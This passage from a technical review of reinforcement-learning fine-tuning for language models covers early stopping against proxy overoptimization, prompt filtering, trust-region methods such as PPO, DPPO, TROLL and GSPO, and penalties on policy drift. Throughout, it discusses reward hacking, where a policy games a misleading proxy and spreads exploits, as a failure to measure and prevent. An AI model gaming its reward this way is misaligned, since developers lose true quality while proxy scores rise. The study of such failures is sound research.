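When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it can no longer go straight, so it follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Let φ be the angle between this new path and the proxy's direction, and suppose the true reward's direction is within θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy from the path, so its angle to the path is φ + θ. If this angle exceeds 90°, true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Each turn at a new face increases φ, so a decline becomes more likely as training continues.

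The rule is to stop once φ + θ could exceed 90°, which happens when

(J(π_new) − J(π_old)) / |η_new − η_old| < sin θ · |R|.

J is the expected total proxy reward, and |R| is the length of the proxy's direction within the space of possible policies. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. Training stops when this gain falls below half its maximum if θ is 30°, or below 17% of its maximum if θ is 10°.

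Stopping here avoids a decline in any true reward within the assumed angle θ of the proxy. If the path turns steadily away from the proxy, as it does under steepest ascent, stopping here also gives the policy with the highest worst-case true reward on the path. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. In randomly generated environments, the average loss was about 10% and the median about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. They consider the rule most suitable when avoiding a decline is essential.

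They did not test it on language models, where measuring the distance between occupancy measures would take a lot of compute and give noisy results. Developers could instead track the gain in proxy reward per unit of KL, though the guarantee wouldn't carry over. This ratio would approach zero when a saturated policy keeps moving without gaining reward, so it could also help reveal neutral drift.

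Another option is to change the objective and keep training. Karwowski and colleagues derive a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy. Training with this penalty maximizes the worst-case true reward over all policies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related method. In each round, the method estimates the policy's occupancy measure, constructs the worst-case reward, and updates the policy against that reward.

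### Filtering out groups with equal rewards

If the proxy is sound but its rewards no longer differ, developers can look for prompts on which they still do. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The expected cost rises steeply as the policy approaches a perfect score. For groups of eight:

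| Solve rate | Groups generated per group kept | Wrong answers in kept groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18% |
| 98% | 6.7 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 125 | 13% |

Filtering greatly over-represents failures. At a solve rate of 99.9%, one answer in 1,000 is wrong, but one in eight is wrong in the groups that survive filtering. Updates therefore stay large no matter how rare failures become. If the only failures left are scoring errors, filtering fills the whole batch with noise.

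Filtering can also concentrate exploits, because it fills the batch with informative groups. In the earlier example with ten unsolvable problems, the exploit would account for about one group in ten. If the loss includes a KL penalty, filtering also removes the penalty on solved prompts.

Gan and colleagues argue that filtering has another drawback: it multiplies the average advantage of right answers by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of wrong answers by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)), where p is the probability of a right answer and G is the group size. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it sampled instead of learning from the rare right ones.

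This conclusion doesn't follow from the factors alone. The average for wrong answers rises because filtering removes all-wrong groups, whose advantages were already zero. The advantages within each remaining group don't change and still add up to zero. Gan and colleagues' remedy, which doubles the advantages of right answers when fewer than half of a group's answers are right, raised average accuracy by about 5% or more over GRPO and DAPO. The extra weight on rare right answers may explain this gain even if filtering has no flaw.

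Evidence that filtering helps is mixed. Gan and colleagues note that it accounted for the largest part of DAPO's original improvement over GRPO. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), however, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% without filtering and 70.6% with it.

### Choosing prompts before sampling

Predicting which prompts will be informative avoids generating answers that would be discarded. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates difficulty during training and keeps prompts with intermediate predicted solve rates. *ThinkPrior* (2026) selects prompts in advance, then uses DAPO's filter to remove any that still turn out uninformative. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples answers in stages and stops once one is right. If every answer is wrong, it substitutes an earlier right answer to the same prompt.

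*Learning on the Job* (2025) aims for a solve rate of 50%, where right-or-wrong rewards vary most. *ReNCE* (2026) uses only prompts on which at least half the answers are wrong, and permanently removes any prompt with a solve rate above 80%. Permanent removal saves computation, but if drift later damages the policy's performance on a removed prompt, no reward will correct it. DAPO's filter is safer in this respect because new failures bring a prompt back into the updates.

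### Failure-prefix conditioning

If developers have no harder prompts, they can make nearly solved ones harder by starting the model partway through one of its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues raised benchmark accuracy from 40.6% to 44.5% this way, as described earlier. For each nearly solved question, they take one wrong answer and cut it off at 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of its length. The model then continues each of these nine openings 32 times. They keep the opening with the success rate closest to 50% and train on the question followed by that opening.

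The exact difficulty mattered little. A target of 25% gave 44.2%, a target of 75% gave 43.9%, and cutting every wrong answer in half gave 44.3%. Cutting answers in half also avoids the search for the best opening, which took 1.94 billion tokens. Finding the rare failures took another 3.32 billion, although the researchers estimate that sampling in stages would reduce this to 0.64 billion.

The trained model recovered better from mistakes. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But it also benefited less from a good start, gaining 12.1 points from the first 30% of a right answer, compared with 20.0 for the original. Training on misleading openings may have made it more likely to abandon sound reasoning too.

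After the first 600 steps, training for another 600 on the same openings did not improve on the best result. Training instead on new failures collected from the improved model brought accuracy to 45.0%. This half-point gain is small enough that choosing the best checkpoint could account for some of it. The experiments also used only one small model and only mathematics.

### Lowering the learning rate to zero

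Finding new prompts restores the signal. Lowering the learning rate instead reduces the policy's movement from every source. Adam's rescaling doesn't cancel this reduction, because Adam multiplies the rescaled step by the learning rate.

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, the earlier random-walk calculation implies that noise would move a parameter by about 18 times the initial learning rate, instead of 32 times at a constant rate. A steady signal would move it by 500 times the initial rate instead of 1,000. Decay therefore reduces useful progress slightly more than it reduces drift. Decay still helps because the policy stops moving at the end, and parameters fluctuating around good values can settle closer to them.

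Decaying the learning rate too early wastes samples. Li and colleagues found that when the batch size doubles, the learning rate should rise by a factor of about √2 to keep the same progress per sample. When they doubled the batch without raising the learning rate, the policy needed 67% more samples to reach the same accuracy. The policy in their experiment was still learning, so the result doesn't measure the benefit of decay near saturation. The long runs by Kim and colleagues and by Khatri and colleagues don't measure it either, because both used constant learning rates.

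A lower learning rate also can't correct a misleading proxy. It slows the decline, but the policy still moves in the wrong direction until the rate reaches zero.

### Whether to continue after a plateau

A policy can keep improving while its training reward stays flat. If developers keep choosing prompts that the policy solves about half the time, the average reward stays near 0.5 however much the policy improves. They can measure the improvement by tracking accuracy on a fixed set of problems.

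Some long runs keep improving. Kim and colleagues cite ProRL, in which many more gradient updates raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, although later measurements showed that the model had also lost some solutions. They also cite BroRL, which sampled hundreds of answers per prompt and improved beyond the point where ProRL had levelled off. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare failure. If a model solves a prompt 99% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a failure, compared with more than 99% of groups of 512.

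Early results are a poor guide to how much a run can eventually improve a model. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns against using short runs to choose between starting models, because the model that improves fastest at first may not end up the best.

Stopping is most justified when held-out quality falls while the proxy rises, since more training on that proxy will probably do further harm. If held-out quality is flat and most groups contain only correct answers, harder prompts or larger groups are worth trying before stopping. If held-out quality is flat while the proxy keeps rising, as in *Better Call Reward*, the reward needs to change.

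## Trust regions and other limits on policy change

Developers who keep a run going can limit how far each update moves the policy, how far the whole run moves it, or both. A limit on each update, called a *trust region*, is meant to keep individual updates reliable. It does little against slow drift, because small steps can add up over a long run.

### Maximizing the estimated gain within a KL limit

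A batch of outputs gives reliable information only about policies close to the one that produced it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned this into a bound. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, and let L be an estimate of J for a new policy, calculated from the old policy's samples. Then

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · KL_max, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

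KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation, ε is the largest advantage in absolute size, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count less. At the old policy, the right-hand side equals the old policy's reward, so an update that maximizes it can't make the policy worse. But C is very large. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, it is 39,600, which permits only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a limit, and the largest KL with the average:

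maximize L(π) subject to average KL(π_old, π) ≤ δ.

This method is TRPO. To solve the problem, it approximates the KL divergence as ½ ΔᵀFΔ, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Here Δ is the change in parameters, and the Fisher matrix F measures how strongly each direction in parameter space affects the outputs. If g is the gradient, the best step is

Δ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g.

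TRPO then shortens this step until the estimated gain is positive and the measured KL is within the limit. If no length passes both checks, it keeps the old policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that these calculations take more compute for larger policies, which makes TRPO hard to use on language models.

Making g a thousand times smaller in this formula leaves Δ unchanged, so TRPO proposes a step to the edge of the trust region however weak the gradient is. This is a problem at saturation, because if the gradient is mostly noise, the step is too. The check on the estimated gain gives little protection because it uses the same batch, and fitting that batch's noise also looks like a gain. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a limit on how much performance one trust-region update can lose, but small losses can add up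 over many updates.

The theory also weakens for long outputs. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that the classical bound lets the estimate be wrong by up to T(T − 1)δ for an output of T tokens, where δ is the largest KL at any token. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this bound is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their best new bound is 8.2, which is still too large to guarantee anything. Another of their bounds, (4/3) · T^1.5 · δ, drops below 1 only when δ is under about 0.000003. The case for trust regions on long outputs therefore rests mainly on experiments.

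### Why clipping doesn't enforce a limit

PPO replaced TRPO's constraint on policy change with clipping. Clipping zeroes a sampled token's gradient only after the policy has moved enough to push the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one outside the allowed range.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio starts at 1, so the first gradient step on each batch is the same as it would be without clipping. The learning rate and the steepness of the objective determine the size of that step. If developers take only one step per batch, clipping never limits the update.

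On later steps, momentum and the updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found the conditions for this in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. On almost all of its simulated control tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) adds that a zero gradient can't pull the policy back once it has left the range.

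The KL divergence between the old and new policies can be large even when every ratio PPO checks is within range. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the policy samples the first. If an update leaves that token at 50%, cuts the second to 0.001% and moves the rest of the second's probability to the third, the sampled token's ratio is 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy is 2.9. Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more possible actions, limiting one action's ratio does not limit the KL divergence.

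Well-tuned PPO can still take small steps. In Engstrom and colleagues' runs on a simulated walking robot, the largest ratios exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL between successive policies stayed within TRPO's limit of 0.07. This KL rose during training in a plain version of PPO with a fixed learning rate, but peaked halfway through training and then fell in the standard version, which lowers the learning rate and has other additions. Both versions used the same clipping, so the optimizer's settings and other implementation details must also have affected step size.

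In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues also tested an adaptive KL penalty. After each update, the algorithm doubles the penalty coefficient if the KL from the previous policy was more than 1.5 times a target, and halves it if the KL was less than the target divided by 1.5. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, this method scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping and −0.39 with no limit. The method is poorly suited to saturation because the coefficient keeps halving when a fading signal makes the policy move less. After ten such updates, the coefficient is about a thousandth of its original size, so the penalty provides little restraint when noise makes up most of the remaining movement.

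### DPPO: limiting the change in probability

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit. PPO allows a token's probability to fall from 99% to 80%, a ratio of 0.81, even though this moves 19 percentage points to other tokens. A rise from 0.01% to 1% moves less than one percentage point, but its ratio of 100 is far outside PPO's range.

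Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), sets a token's gradient to zero if the gradient would push the probability further from its old value and

|π(y) − μ(y)| > δ.

Here μ(y) is the token's probability in the program that generated the text. A version that limits the KL between two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, works similarly. With δ set to 0.1 for illustration, the ranges are:

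| Old probability | PPO's range, ε = 0.2 | DPPO's range, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008% to 0.012% | 0% to 10.01% |
| 2% | 1.6% to 2.4% | 0% to 12% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 99% | 79.2% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

Qi and colleagues tested DPPO close to saturation, on the same small set of solvable problems used in the earlier value-model experiments. DPPO was stable and reached almost full reward. Methods with no trust region collapsed despite a very small learning rate, as the probabilities computed by the generating and training programs grew further apart. In the value-model experiments, the reward likewise collapsed with PPO and stayed stable with DPPO.

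To find the cause of the collapse, the DPPO researchers took an unstable method and blocked an update only when the answer had a negative advantage and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold. The result matters near a perfect score, where the few remaining failures have large negative advantages.

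The same researchers also removed PPO's limits only for tokens with probabilities below 10%. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit sped up learning at first, until entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. In larger runs on models with up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with higher scores on the AIME competitions.

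However, DPPO's limit is no more binding than PPO's. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO also zeroes a gradient only after the policy has left the trust region. DPPO also lets rare behaviours spread faster. A token with a probability of 0.01% can reach 10% on one batch before its gradient stops. If PPO's upper limit held exactly, the same rise would take about 38 batches. The faster spread helps when the rare token begins a correct solution, but the token could also begin an exploit.

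### TROLL: projecting onto a KL limit

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with a projection. At each position in the text, TROLL finds the distribution closest to the new policy's whose KL divergence from the old policy's is at most ε. The solution is a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities:

π ∝ exp((η log π_old + log π_new) / (η + 1)).

The algorithm chooses η so that the KL is exactly ε, and leaves distributions already within the limit unchanged. Suppose the old policy chose each of two tokens half the time, the new one chooses the first 98% of the time, and ε is 0.1. The projected policy then chooses the first token 72% of the time, and η is about 3.1.

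TROLL uses the projected distribution only in the training objective, so the network itself can still be outside the limit. Unlike clipping, TROLL therefore adds a term that pulls the network's output towards the projection. To save memory, it keeps only the most likely tokens, and 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

Becker and colleagues compared TROLL with clipping on dense models of up to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B, the success rates on held-out problems from the training collection were:

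| Algorithm | With clipping | With TROLL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| GSPO | 0% (diverged) | 70.6% |

On other mathematics benchmarks, GRPO gained only one point and Dr. GRPO lost 0.3, while PPO gained more than eight. On programming problems, TROLL raised GRPO's success rates by 7 to 18 points across model sizes. A tighter KL limit slowed learning without changing the final result, and a looser one gave worse results. TROLL and clipping constrained about the same number of tokens, so TROLL's advantage did not come from constraining more tokens.

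### Limits on whole responses

The reward usually applies to a whole response, so some methods apply the limit to the whole response too. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced GSPO, which clips the ratio

s = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens. Their limits are 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004. These look extremely tight, but they apply to an average over tokens. A 1,000-token response can become 1.49 times as likely before GSPO clips it, since 1.0004¹⁰⁰⁰ is 1.49.

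GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster in tests on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Zheng and colleagues attribute the faster learning to less noisy gradients. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the clipping is responsible. In its experiments, removing GSPO's ratio from the gradient while keeping the clipping hardly changed the learning curves. GSPO diverged in Becker and colleagues' tests on dense models, so its stability may depend on the model or the settings.

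An average can hide large changes in individual tokens' probabilities. If one token becomes ten times as likely and another becomes a tenth as likely, s remains 1. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that when s leaves the range, GSPO discards every token in the response, including those whose probabilities barely changed.

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, uses the maximum KL across positions instead of the average, and leaves a response out of the update if any position exceeds the limit. This keeps unreliable responses out of the gradient estimate but doesn't bring the two policies closer. It could introduce a bias, because long responses have more chances to exceed the limit. If each position exceeds the limit with probability 0.0001, masking removes about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones. Where wrong answers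 tend to be longer, masking would remove more negative advantages than positive ones, and the net advantage would become positive.

No single measure of distance between policies has proved best. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which treats PPO and its recent variants as special cases of one method, reports that results depend strongly on which divergence the algorithm limits and how it estimates that divergence.

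### How small steps add up over a run

After each batch, the trust region moves along with the policy, so a limit on every step puts no useful limit on the run. The approximation ½ ΔᵀFΔ gives a rough idea of how the steps add up, because it makes the KL grow with the square of the distance moved. If one step has a KL of k, then T steps in the same direction go T times as far and have a total KL of T²k. If the directions are random, the squared distances add up instead, which gives Tk. If any two steps have an average cosine similarity of c, the total is

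k · (T + T(T − 1)c).

For steps with a KL of 0.00001 each:

| Steps | Random directions | Cosine similarity of 0.01 | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |

The approximation holds only for small changes, so the largest values show little more than that the policy has moved very far. Momentum also makes consecutive steps similar, even when the gradients are pure noise. With β₁ = 0.9, momentum multiplies the totals for random directions by up to 19, so 1,000 steps would produce a KL of about 0.19.

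A trust region with a limit of, for example, 0.01 per update would not restrict any of these steps. Trust regions protect the policy against a single destructive batch, but they do almost nothing to limit neutral drift and nothing to limit small, consistent biases, which move the policy much further. With a cosine similarity of only 0.01 between steps, a policy reaches a KL of 10 in 10,000 steps.

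### Limits on the total change

To restrain a whole run, developers need a fixed point of comparison or a restriction on which changes are possible:

| Limit | Effect on neutral drift | Cost in learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards a fixed reference | Stops it from building up | Opposes useful changes as well |
| KL penalty that depends on the advantage | Stops it when rewards are equal, but weakly restrains high-scoring outputs | Lower for high-scoring outputs |
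| Moving the reference to the current policy | Slows it between resets | Small |
| Moving the policy back towards an earlier one | Undoes part of it | Loses some recent gains |
| Low-rank adapters | Redirect it into fewer directions | Apparently small in short runs |
| Chi-squared penalty | Stops it from building up | High for rare correct solutions |

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy pulls harder as the policy moves further from the reference, so random drift levels off. If the penalty undoes 1% of the displacement at each step, the policy typically stays within the distance it would drift in 50 steps without the penalty, however long the run lasts. The penalty also opposes useful changes to the policy, so one strong enough to suppress drift quickly can keep the solve rate down.

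**Adaptive penalties.** To reduce this cost, Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, make the coefficient depend on each output's advantage A. Their loss for GRPO is

L_PG + (β₀ − A) · KL(π, π_ref),

where L_PG is the usual clipped loss. For language models they set β₀ to 0.04 and clip A to between −0.04 and 0.04, so the coefficient ranges from 0 to 0.08. They report that this improves on GRPO with a fixed penalty.

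When all rewards are equal, the advantage A is zero and the method becomes an ordinary KL penalty, which is what a saturated policy needs. If one of eight answers fails, the normalized advantages are +0.38 for the seven right answers and −2.65 for the wrong one. Both values are far beyond the clipping limits, so the right answers get no penalty and the wrong one gets a coefficient of 0.08. The average coefficient falls to 0.01, a quarter of its usual value, even if the failure was a scoring error. An exploit with a high proxy score also gets no penalty, so the method weakens the constraint where a misleading proxy does the most harm.

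**Resets.** ProRL periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy and restarted the optimizer. This lets learning continue after the KL penalty has begun to hold it back, but the penalty then limits drift only within each stage. If every stage ends at a KL of 0.5 from its own reference, the KL from the original policy after eight stages could be about 4 if the stages move in random directions, or 32 if they all move in the same direction. A reset also builds earlier drift into the reference. If bullet points have spread from 50% to 60% of answers before a reset, the penalty afterwards pulls the policy towards 60%.

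Elastic Reset, an earlier method, instead periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its own past parameters, then restarts that average from the original model. Each reset undoes some of the drift and some of the progress, and further training has to recover the progress. If the drifted traits don't affect the reward, nothing pushes the policy to drift toward them again.

With **low-rank adapters**, developers freeze a full parameter matrix W and train a small addition BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 66,000.

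*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training only low-rank adapters can replace a KL penalty. In short GRPO runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, training adapters without the penalty preserved accuracy and took less time. KL divergence from the starting policy increased with adapter rank.

Their theorem also gives an upper bound on the KL that rises with the rank, but rank has a fairly small effect in it. For a matrix of d by k, the bound depends on

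C · (2√r + √d + √k)²,

where C grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, raising the rank from 8 to 64 increases this quantity by 16%, while doubling the number of steps at least doubles it. The theorem also assumes a single layer and plain SGD. Rottman and colleagues present it as a qualitative explanation and call for tests on longer runs.

Adapters limit the directions in which the policy can move, but not how far. They should reduce random drift because noise has fewer parameters to move, but a tenfold higher learning rate would multiply the KL from that drift by 100. Rottman and colleagues also cite work by Schulman in which rank-1 adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning. This suggests that adapters don't hinder learning much, but an adapter that can learn a useful skill can probably also learn an exploit.

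**Chi-squared divergence.** Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in 2024 to replace the KL penalty with one based on

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1,

which they apply to occupancy measures. Squaring π makes it very costly to turn a rare output into a more common one. In the earlier example of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a policy produced an extremely high-scoring output once in 1,000 samples, although the reference would produce it once in a billion. The KL divergence was only 0.013, but χ² is about 1,000.

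Limiting χ² also gives a guarantee about the true reward. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let ρ > 0 be the correlation between the two rewards there. The proxy is then a combination of the true reward and an uncorrelated error. A change of policy can shift the average error by at most √χ² standard deviations, so

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

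With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy reaches the same proxy gain with χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, which no longer rules out a decline.

For small changes in common traits, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so neither penalty has much advantage over the other against neutral drift. If the share of responses with bullet points rises from 50% to 60%, the KL is 0.02 and χ² is 0.04. When a rare behaviour becomes common, χ² rises much more than KL, whether the behaviour is good or bad. If a policy improves from solving a problem 0.1% of the time to 90%, the KL on that problem is 5.9, but χ² is about 809. A χ² penalty strong enough to prevent rare exploits could therefore also prevent the policy from learning its rarest correct solutions.

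### Distance and direction

The same KL divergence can reflect very different changes in behaviour. A divergence of 0.02 is enough to raise a policy's solve rate on a problem from 50% to 60%, the share of its answers with bullet points from 50% to 60%, or the rate of an exploit from 0.1% to 1.25%. A KL limit permits all three changes equally, and the gradient determines which of them happens.

A better trust region can therefore speed up a decline as well as an improvement. When two models were trained on reward-model scores, DPPO raised the scores faster and further than GRPO did. If the reward model were a misleading proxy, the same efficiency would lead to overoptimization sooner. One of the DPPO-trained models was evaluated on AlpacaEval 2.0 and showed no sign of this, winning 80.9% of comparisons after adjustment for length. But that evaluation relied on a separate judge, and the same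 evidence could not have come from measuring the size of the policy's steps or its distance from the reference policy.
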